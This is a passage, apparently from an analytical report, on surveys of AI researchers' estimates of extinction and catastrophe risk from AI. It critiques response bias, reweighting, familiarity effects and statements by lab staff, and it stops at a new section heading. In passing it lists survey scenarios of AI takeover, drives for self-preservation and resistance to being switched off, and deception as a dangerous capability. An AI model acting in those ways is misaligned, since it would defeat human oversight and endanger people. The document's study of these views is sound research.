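Reweighting can correct for visible differences between the respondents and the field by counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily and those of over-represented groups less. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), while residents of Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. To match the membership, each US resident's answer would count as 0.60 (35 ÷ 58) and each answer from Asia and the Pacific as 3.25 (26 ÷ 8).

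This changes the result only if the regions disagree. The first two rows of the table give the real shares, and the other rows use invented levels of agreement.

| | United States | Asia and the Pacific | Elsewhere | Unweighted result | Reweighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 58% | 8% | 34% | – | – |
| Share of ACL members | 35% | 26% | 39% | – | – |
| Agreement if all regions think alike | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
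| Agreement if Asia and the Pacific worry more | 30% | 60% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Agreement if Asia and the Pacific worry less | 40% | 20% | 33% | 36% | 32% |

The skew also affected the result for another of the survey's statements, that a model trained only on text could understand language. Overall, 51% agreed, including 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. If everyone outside the United States counts as one group, reweighting lowers the total to roughly 46%. Region probably mattered less for the catastrophe statement, since the ten strongest links that Michael and colleagues found between personal characteristics and answers don't include one between region and that statement.

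Reweighting has weaknesses too. Only about 26 of the 327 respondents were from Asia and the Pacific, and about three lived in India. Even if the 26 were a random sample of their region, their answers would have a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points, and reweighting would more than triple their weight in the results. Reweighting also works only if the 26 think like the colleagues who didn't answer. The membership figures are only a stand-in for the eligible population. Students make up 53% of ACL members and 35% of respondents, but many student members may not have the two recent papers that the survey required.

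Michael and his colleagues think Twitter was probably one of the largest sources of bias in their survey. 37% of respondents had heard of the survey there, and 76% either posted on Twitter or followed others. The team can't correct for this by reweighting because they don't know how many of the 6,323 researchers use Twitter. Another 15% of respondents had heard of the survey by word of mouth or personal communication, which favours people close to the team.

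It is hard to guess how this affected the 36%. People who read arguments about AI on Twitter may be more worried than their colleagues, or more tired of the subject. But few of the survey's statements were about danger, so people worried about catastrophe had no special reason to take part.

### What AI Impacts checked in 2023

Grace and colleagues had a list of the people they invited, so they could compare those who answered with those who did not. They drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up each person's gender, region, employer, citations and the year they began their PhD. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The overall response rate was 15%, so about 9% of those in industry and about 13% of those in Asia answered. In the peer-reviewed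 version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues write that most groups responded at similar rates, which fits Asia better than industry.

GovAI's 2019 check also found that respondents had fewer citations and were more likely to be academics, so the pattern is probably real, but its effect on the 2023 results seems small. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the samples. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so a survey that reached more of them would probably produce slightly higher estimates overall.

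This comparison detects only differences in publicly recorded traits. Suppose professors who worry about AI answered the survey, while others of the same age and sex, at similar universities and with equally successful careers, ignored it because they found the worry silly. Respondents and nonrespondents would match on every trait compared, but the survey would greatly overstate concern about AI.

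The AI Impacts invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that interest in risk wouldn't affect who responded. Risk estimates can be high when people know the subject in advance, as they were among the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*. Still, the invitation named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

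Paying respondents also makes participation depend less on their opinions, because someone who wants $50 for about 16 minutes' work doesn't need to care about the topic. The money probably attracts students more than well-paid company researchers, which may be one reason so few people in industry answered.

Grace and her colleagues also argue that a 15% response rate is normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. That is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

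About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%. The same reasoning gave a range of 2% to 97% for the NLP survey, and the result is reassuring here only because so few people are missing. If it were applied to the 85% who never responded, the median could be zero.

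### Are worried researchers likelier to answer?

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who did respond. The commenter credited the team with trying to reduce the problem but remained sceptical of a survey that 85% of those invited did not answer.

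Some evidence supports this view. AI Impacts says that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, since a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. It also knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, as Thomas Dietterich did. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. The first group made up about 40% of respondents (1,113 people). Nobody knows what share of nonrespondents had thought that much about the subject, but if it is much smaller, the survey overstates the field's concern.

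Few respondents seem to be committed to AI safety, which is evidence against the idea that such people skewed the results. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share from the AI safety community. Without them, the median for extremely bad outcomes is still 5%, though excluding them doesn't correct for sceptics who never answered. AI Impacts also points out that the median was the same in 2016, when its response rate was somewhat higher.

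The 2024 wave is harder to interpret because it had a lower response rate and a higher median. Critics would expect this if the least worried people had stopped answering, but the median would also rise if researchers had become more worried.

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but only 15% of those invited responded. For the median across everyone invited to be 5% or more, at least half of them must hold that view. Respondents who hold it make up 8.7% of everyone invited, so the other 41.3% must come from nonrespondents, about 49% of whom would have to agree. If only 48% of nonrespondents agree, less than ten points below the share of respondents, the median falls below 5%.

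AI Impacts discusses whether "massive bias" could have produced its results, but a much smaller bias could change the median. The broader finding, that many researchers give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, is more robust. If only a quarter of everyone invited held that view, the share among nonrespondents would have to be about 19%, nearly 40 points lower than among respondents. These surveys contain no evidence of a gap that large.

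The same method can test the effect of the known refusals. A small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents had declined because of their opinions, though AI Impacts thinks the real share is lower. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the remaining nonrespondents resembled the respondents, 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%, and the median would not change.

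About 15% of the people who looked at the questions also left without answering any. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the share giving at least 5% among everyone who looked would fall to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. That is unlikely, because extinction came up only on the third page and many had probably left by then.

A smaller survey with a higher response rate could settle more of this dispute than another large one. Suppose a team invited 700 authors at random and used higher payments and personal calls to get 420 of them to answer. If 47% of the 420 put extinction at 10% or more, the margin of error would be about five points, wider than in 2023. But the possible range for all 700 would narrow to between 28%, if none of the nonrespondents held that view, and 68%, if all of them did.

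### What a list of authors leaves out

Some people are missing from the surveys but don't count as nonrespondents, because they were never on the invitation list. In 2023, Grace's team had no working address for about 15% of the authors it identified. The requirement to have published leaves a more serious gap. An engineer who keeps a large training run going, or tests a model before its release, may know the model's failures better than most professors do, but is on the list only if they are named on a paper. UCL's list of preprint authors was longer but still left out anyone who hadn't written a preprint.

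The list also leaves out researchers whose employers publish less than they used to. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks this probably left researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI under-represented in the 2024 wave. The low response rate in industry is a separate problem. If industry researchers on the list answer less often than academics, the team can give more weight to those who do answer. Such weighting would hardly have changed the 2023 extinction estimate, because both groups had a median of 5%.

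Giving industry respondents extra weight can't make up for the absence of people whose employers don't let them publish, because it works only if they think like the industry researchers who can publish. The two groups may have quite different jobs. In the NLP survey, 62% of industry respondents described their job as "publication-oriented", which would fit few people at a company that keeps its results secret.

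The same gap also makes it harder to compare results over time. A researcher who leaves a university for a company that publishes little will drop off the list, and a new PhD student may take their place. If the people who move differ from their former colleagues in how worried they are, the results will shift between waves even though the six venues stay the same.

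## Subfield and familiarity with arguments about AI risk

Survey results may be skewed if respondents have read more about AI risk than non-respondents and that reading affects their opinions. Respondents' subfields could matter too, since someone who trains robots to fold laundry may see different dangers from someone who tests language models for deception.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey could show whether concern differs by subfield, because the team asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. But in the appendix that compares groups, Grace and colleagues break down the extinction estimates by employer, region and how much respondents had thought about the issue, not by area. Comparing the NLP researchers' 36% with the conference authors' 5% can't show whether subfields differ either, because the two groups answered different questions. Some surveys allow a coarser comparison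 between people who work on AI safety and other AI researchers.

### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people during the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, and about 10% responded. Most of the people he emailed were NeurIPS authors. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the same fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers. The paper gives no dates for the survey.

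Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety terms were:

- the alignment problem;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems that become more capable than people;
- instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will share some subgoals, such as self-preservation;
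- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

One third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Specialised machine learning terms also defeated many people, with 43% having at most heard of empirical risk minimization and 41% of Markov random fields. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

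Respondents then rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The table shows shortened versions of seven of the statements. The last three columns give average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed, all respondents | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
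|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
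| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers answered very differently from the other two groups, but there were very few of them, probably seven, because all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. By the same reasoning, the other columns fit 55 academics and 14 people in industry. The gap between safety researchers and the others on whether risks are overstated is too wide to be due to chance, but seven people, most of them from one fellowship, aren't a representative sample of the field.

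Although 77% agreed with the statement in the first row, 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought that researchers should take the risks seriously but that public debate exaggerates them.

Field found that the answers reflected two outlooks, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who expected future systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that humans could switch them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People with this first outlook generally wanted AGI sooner. Respondents who expected AI to have drives for self-preservation also tended to want researchers to be concerned. The outlooks describe correlations between answers and don't divide the 111 respondents into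 two camps.

### How strong the link with familiarity is

The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (three or four people) thought they could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

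The seven safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. They knew the safety terms best, and their average answer on whether risks are overstated was 1.57, half the full sample's 3.13. If all seven said they knew instrumental convergence well, and familiarity made no difference to anyone else's answer, Field's published averages and percentages imply that the full sample would still show a correlation of about −0.2. Recalculating the correlation without the seven would show whether it holds among the other researchers, but the paper gives only the figure for the full sample.

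Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. But the familiarity questions tested whether respondents knew certain terms, and a person can know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51% agreed with its central prediction that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation.

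The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. A sceptic could reverse Field's argument and say that people worry because they know less about how existing systems work. Some respondents had read an argument and rejected it. One criticised a passage Field had supplied for extrapolating "naively from a graph".

### Amount of thought in the AI Impacts survey

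The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had a much larger sample, found a similar pattern. The median probability of extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of machines smarter than people, and 5% among those who had not. The survey measured how much respondents had thought about the subject, not how well they knew the arguments, and someone could think about it often without reading any safety research.

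The difference doesn't appear in the medians for the broader question about long-run outcomes, where both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. People who had thought more gave extremely good outcomes a higher median probability, 15% against 10%.

One table in the 2024 preprint makes the difference look far larger, but it is probably wrong. In it, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table in the same appendix lists the first group's median as 5%, which would be impossible if 71% of them had answered above 10%.

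The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two figures. In the table, 41% of people who had thought a lot gave extremely *good* outcomes more than a 10% chance. If the 41% and the 71% change places, the comparison for extremely bad outcomes becomes 41% against 34%, which fits both the medians and the 38% reported for all respondents. Until the team confirms the figures, the 71% is not reliable evidence that thinking about AI makes researchers pessimistic.

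### AI safety and governance specialists

Surveys show that people who work on AI risk full time disagree considerably. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, along with some independent ones, in August 2020, and 75 (56%) responded. Their median estimate of the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%.

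They also had to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and estimate how likely different scenarios were to have caused it. The five named scenarios were a takeover by a single hostile system, a takeover by many systems that had learned to seek influence, a gradual loss of control to systems pursuing easily measured goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of these, and 20% for "other scenarios".

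Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each. The median respondent put half of the total probability on the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

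In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied. He first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

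The 2020 question drew lower answers than Bensinger's from a similar group of people, although it should have drawn higher ones because it covered every way AI could cause a catastrophe. Bensinger's wording may explain part of the difference, since a future much better than the present could still be "drastically less" than the best possible one. One respondent who answered 20% said the figure would be lower if only a destroyed or terrible future counted.

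The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's post reporting the figures, suspected that people with high estimates were over-represented, or that something about the survey had encouraged high answers. Yet the respondents were less worried than Bensinger had predicted. He had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to answer above 10% on a claim close to his first question. Among the safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) answered above 10%.

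The specialists' median of 10% in 2020 is the same as the conference authors' median in December 2024, and twice the authors' median in 2022 and 2023. The questions were worded differently, and the specialists may have changed their minds since 2020. Still, the figures don't support the idea that extinction-level risk concerns only a small group of safety researchers whose estimates are far from the rest of the field's.

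### The panel of 272 experts

The three-round MIT study of late 2025 is a more recent survey of people who study AI's harms, but its questions were about smaller disasters. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI research laboratory or policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of 826 people invited from the team's database or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 participants came through a public form and professional networks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds and that 79% were from Europe or North America.

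Experts rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The risk they rated most likely to cause catastrophe was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can, for example, develop weapons, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. On average, experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional precautions, and a 12% chance if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

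The 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. One million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or equally serious damage to something like democracy would all have counted. The figure is also a mean, so a minority of very high answers may have raised it. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it doesn't cover the possibility that worried experts were more likely to join.)

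The panel did not agree on what to worry about most. Each expert chose three of the 24 risks, so an even spread would have had 12.5% of experts choosing each risk. Only 26.8% chose the most popular one, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The next most popular were centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

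Experts gave probabilities only for risks they knew about, so the 21.5% comes from specialists in dangerous capabilities, whereas the whole panel chose the top concerns. The study's organisers acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own area. The data are public, so anyone could start to test this by checking whether experts chose risks from their own areas more often than other experts chose those same risks.

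### Specialists and forecasters in the 2022 tournament

In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists had a chance to persuade outsiders. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The MIT study cites "roughly a 3% chance" as the view of forecasters in the tournament, but that matches only the AI specialists' median.

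Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. The estimates should have moved closer together if superforecasters had been less worried only because they hadn't heard the arguments, or if specialists had been more worried only because nobody had challenged them.

The two groups may have weighed the same arguments differently. A specialist might give more weight to how AI systems could escape control, and a superforecaster to how rarely predictions of disaster come true. The superforecasters' past success at predicting events doesn't show who was right, because it comes from questions that could be settled within a few years. (FRI's experiment with odds is a further reason to distrust the exact percentages.)

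### Does learning raise concern, or does concern lead to learning?

People who know more about AI risk may be more worried because the arguments persuaded them, or they may have read about the subject because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own result. A survey that measures knowledge and concern at the same time can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict that the best-informed respondents will be the most worried.

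Field tried to test the first explanation with an experiment. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment. The fourth, from *WIRED*, was about preventing misuse of AI and didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but Field found no clear effect.

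The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two passages on the statement about overstated risks, Field would have needed around 250 readers of each, or fewer if the analysis used their earlier answers. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the experiment did not test the effect of spending months on the subject.

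A longer event in March 2026 had a clearer effect. An audience at Harvard heard MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. A moderator then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after it, as shown below. (One person had heard nothing about the subject beforehand and is not in the table.)

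| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Hearing the arguments probably persuaded some newcomers. But the study had no control group, Soares co-wrote the paper, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. Nobody knows whether the change lasted, or whether an hour with a persuasive sceptic would have lowered the estimates by as much. Most of the audience worked outside academia or had retired, so AI researchers might have reacted differently.

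The answers from before the event are good evidence that people can worry about AI before they know the arguments well. The average estimate was already 50.5%, and people who knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew them less well. So the newcomers were already worried when they arrived, and may have attended for that reason. The same could happen in research if students who already fear AI choose to work on safety and then learn its vocabulary.

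Learning more does not always strengthen people's initial beliefs. In the 2020 survey of specialists, 69% said they thought a catastrophe caused by a single hostile AI system was less likely than they had thought in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these people may have come to expect a different AI catastrophe to happen first. The result also depends on how well people remember their earlier views, and it leaves out anyone who became less worried and changed careers.

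The evidence suggests that both processes occur, but it can't show how much of the gap between safety researchers and their colleagues each one explains. Selection is the better supported explanation for why the gap is so large, because the tournament's long debates changed little and the Harvard audience was worried before the talk began.

A study that followed people over time could better explain why AI safety researchers give higher estimates of risk. Researchers could ask several hundred new PhD students for their estimates before they chose a specialism, and ask them again three years later. If those who went into AI safety gave a median of 15% both times while their classmates stayed at 5%, selection would explain the gap. If both groups started at 5% and only the future safety researchers rose to 15%, something must have changed their minds after they started their PhDs.

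Researchers' estimates of AI risk might be influenced by the arguments themselves or by the company of worried colleagues. To separate these explanations, a university could randomly assign volunteers to a term-long course on the case for and against catastrophic AI risk or to an equally long course on another subject. Tests at the end would show whether students could explain both sides, which measures knowledge better than asking whether they recognise a term. If the two groups still gave different estimates of the risk a year later, the course would be the most likely reason.

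## Seniority, employer and country

AI researchers' views on risk may vary with their seniority, whether they work at a company or in academia, and the country where they trained. The fairest way to test this is to compare groups within one survey, because everyone answered the same question at the same time. Most of the surveys recorded these details, but their organisers have published few risk estimates broken down by group.

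### Seniority

In 2023, AI Impacts measured seniority by how long respondents had worked in the field and how often other researchers had cited them. Grace and colleagues tested whether either measure affected forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, and found no significant effect. Their preprint gives no extinction estimates by seniority. The timing result is a poor substitute, because researchers who expect such machines at the same time can disagree about how dangerous they will be.

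The benchmark 5% median comes from a fairly junior group rather than from the field's leaders. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it since 2018. Many were probably still students or had recently finished their PhDs.

Some prominent researchers took part, including Yoshua Bengio, who agreed to be named. But people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

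Their lower response rate probably had little effect on the overall result. If a fifth of those invited had that many citations, they would make up about 14% of respondents. If only 30% of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of all respondents, weighting them as a fifth of the sample would lower the 47% by about one percentage point. Highly cited researchers' views could therefore be far from the average without noticeably changing the overall result.

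The 2022 NLP survey reached more senior people. Of the 327 respondents, 41% were faculty or senior managers, 23% postdocs or other junior professionals, and 33% PhD students. In the text of their preprint, Michael and colleagues break down the answers on catastrophe only by gender and minority status, and refer readers to the survey's website for more detailed comparisons.

The preprint lists the ten strongest correlations between a personal characteristic and an answer, the weakest of which is 0.19. The list doesn't include the correlation between seniority and the catastrophe statement, so it can't be stronger than that. But senior researchers could still have answered quite differently from the rest. If 25% of faculty and senior managers had found a catastrophe plausible, and 43% of everyone else had, the correlation would be only about 0.18.

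Respondents who had published a lot were more likely to have a different doubt, about the scientific value of most NLP research. Michael and his colleagues looked for sets of answers that vary together, and called one of them "Jaded Empiricism". Its five strongest features include this doubt and having at least 21 publications, but not the answer to the catastrophe statement. The set accounts for only 4.0% of the differences between respondents, so the pattern is weak.

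GovAI also collected citation counts for its 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues mention that respondents' ratings of thirteen issues differed by gender and country of study, but they mention no differences by citations. In UCL's survey, 71% of respondents had a PhD. O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether respondents' main worry varied with several characteristics, but not with career stage. None of these results shows whether professors fear a catastrophe more than their students do.

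### Employers in general

In 2023, company researchers and academics had the same median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, 5%. Employers can give researchers reasons to understate or overstate this risk. A company may gain if its staff call AI safe, since that makes strict regulation less likely, but it may also gain from talk of extinction if that makes its products sound powerful. Strong pressure in either direction should have made the two groups' medians differ.

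The table gives the medians that Grace and colleagues published for the October 2023 survey. The last four columns come from the question about long-run outcomes. The median for a neutral outcome was 20% in every group. Regions refer to where respondents took their undergraduate degrees. The table has a dash because the appendix gives an extinction median for Europe, also 5%, but none for "other location".

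| Group | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 5% | 12.75% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Academia | 5% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Asia | 10% | 15% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 5% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Other location | – | 10% | 25% | 17.5% | 5% |

Industry researchers gave slightly higher probabilities to good outcomes than academics did, but the two groups had the same median for both kinds of bad outcome.

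Equal medians can hide a real difference between sectors, because a group's median can be 5% whether 35% or 49% of its members answer 10% or more. Each sector's mean, or the share answering at least 10%, would be more informative, but the appendix compares the sectors only by their medians. It also doesn't give each group's size or specify which of the three versions of the extinction question the medians refer to.

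Grace and colleagues treat the similar results across employers and regions as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The similarity makes it unlikely that the overall median depends on the mix of academics and company researchers in the sample, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects both groups. If worried researchers in both universities and companies were more likely to respond, both medians would be too high and would still match.

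In the NLP survey, 82% of academics agreed that private firms have too much influence on the direction of the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Only about 72 of the 327 respondents worked in industry, so chance could move their figure by some 11 points, but that is too little to explain the 24-point gap. Working in industry had a correlation of −0.25 with agreement, the strongest correlation between any personal characteristic and any answer in the survey.

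The sectors also differed on whether NLP researchers should take more from fields such as cognitive science and sociolinguistics, with 85% of academics and 68% of people in industry saying they should. Both questions concern how researchers should work and who sets the agenda, and universities and companies have different interests in those matters. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war would hurt both, so there is less reason to expect them to disagree about that risk.

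The published correlations fit this expectation but don't confirm it. The ten strongest don't include one between sector and the catastrophe statement. But only a minority of respondents worked in industry, and when one group is small, even a large difference in opinion produces only a modest correlation. For example, if 20% of industry respondents and 41% of everyone else had found a catastrophe plausible, the correlation would be about 0.18, too weak for the list. Field's survey included too few people in industry for a useful comparison.

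"Industry" is a broad label in all these surveys. It covers a researcher who predicts demand for a supermarket chain as well as one who trains language models at OpenAI.

### Staff of frontier laboratories

The 5% median for industry is therefore weak evidence of what staff think at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff have taken part in the AI Impacts surveys. The list of people who agreed to be named in 2023 includes a Neel Nanda, presumably the DeepMind researcher who has since spoken publicly about extinction. But according to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks such people were probably under-represented in the December 2024 wave, and it didn't set out to measure the views of any one company's staff.

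Most of what the public knows about the opinions of AI firms' employees comes from letters and personal statements. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of these employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". We can't tell from that number how common their view is without knowing how many employees could have signed. The signers would be about 10% of 11,000 employees, but only about 2% of 55,000.

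Even if the number of people who could have signed the letter were known, the share who signed would be closer to a minimum than to an estimate of support. People who agreed with the letter may never have seen it, may have objected to one of its sentences, or may have feared for their jobs. Employees of AI firms also include lawyers and sales staff, whose opinions a survey of researchers would leave out. Signatures also don't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could sign the same text.

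Some employees have given their own estimates. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda puts it at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade is greater than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

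Estimates of this size are common among conference authors. In December 2024, 51% of AI Impacts respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%. Nanda's figure is close to the middle of that group, and only Irving's is clearly in the most worried quarter. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than it looks, because it covers ten years while the general AI Impacts question has no deadline. These statements are therefore weak evidence that people inside the laboratories are much more worried than other researchers, though people inside may have reasons for worry that outsiders lack.

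The L.A. Times article attributes the estimate to Hubinger alone and gives the period as the next decade, but the summary above the article attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the period as "this decade". The current decade ends in little more than three years, so the summary makes the same probability a much more urgent warning.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, the L.A. Times reports. He had also worked at OpenAI, so he had met many of the people he was describing. But his claim doesn't specify what share of them think this or how likely they think it is, and someone who thinks there is a 1% chance can agree that AI "could" kill everyone.

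Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. NLP researchers greatly overestimated how much their field believed in scaling, though their estimates of its views on catastrophe were much more accurate. Coxon's impression would be most misleading if he mainly talked about the risk with people who shared his concern.

It is clearer how people came to be included in the video testimonies that Palisade Research released in September 2026 than in the letter, because Palisade describes how it found its subjects. It approached contacts, and mainly those with something to say agreed to take part. It recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania wrote about the series. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Worried employees were probably more likely than unworried ones to remain in the group at each step of this selection.

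The companies are also unevenly represented. The only person from Anthropic among the 12 people interviewed is Jeffrey Ladish, who no longer works there. Nobody could use the series to compare the views of Anthropic's staff with those of DeepMind's, or to estimate the average opinion at either company. In the Jerusalem Post's headline, "AI researchers" warn about their companies. That is accurate for the people interviewed, but a reader could easily think it refers to the whole profession.

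The interviews are better evidence of how people reason. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both men are worried, so staying at an AI company doesn't show that someone is unconcerned or disagrees with colleagues who resigned.

Such decisions would also affect survey results. If a laboratory's most worried employees resign, the average estimate of risk among its remaining staff falls, even if nobody changes their mind. Hiring more people to work on safety would raise it. A survey of current staff would miss Coxon and Ladish, so a change between two rounds of the survey could reflect people joining or leaving.

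When the conversation turned to marketing, another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. The warning is fair, but it leaves unclear whether she would be likely to overstate the risk or understate it. Irving has criticised the companies directly, which is hard to explain as advertising for them. He told Reuters that a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace of development did not go far enough, because companies overstate how much they depend on one another and could each stop on their own.

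A survey of laboratory staff could avoid most of these problems if an outside team drew names at random from a company's full list of researchers. The company would have to supply the list without learning who answered or what they said. If the team used the AI Impacts wording, readers could compare the results with conference authors' answers. The team should also report safety teams' answers separately. Otherwise, researchers at a company with a large safety team might seem more worried than those at another company, even if the other staff at both held the same opinions.

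### Country of study

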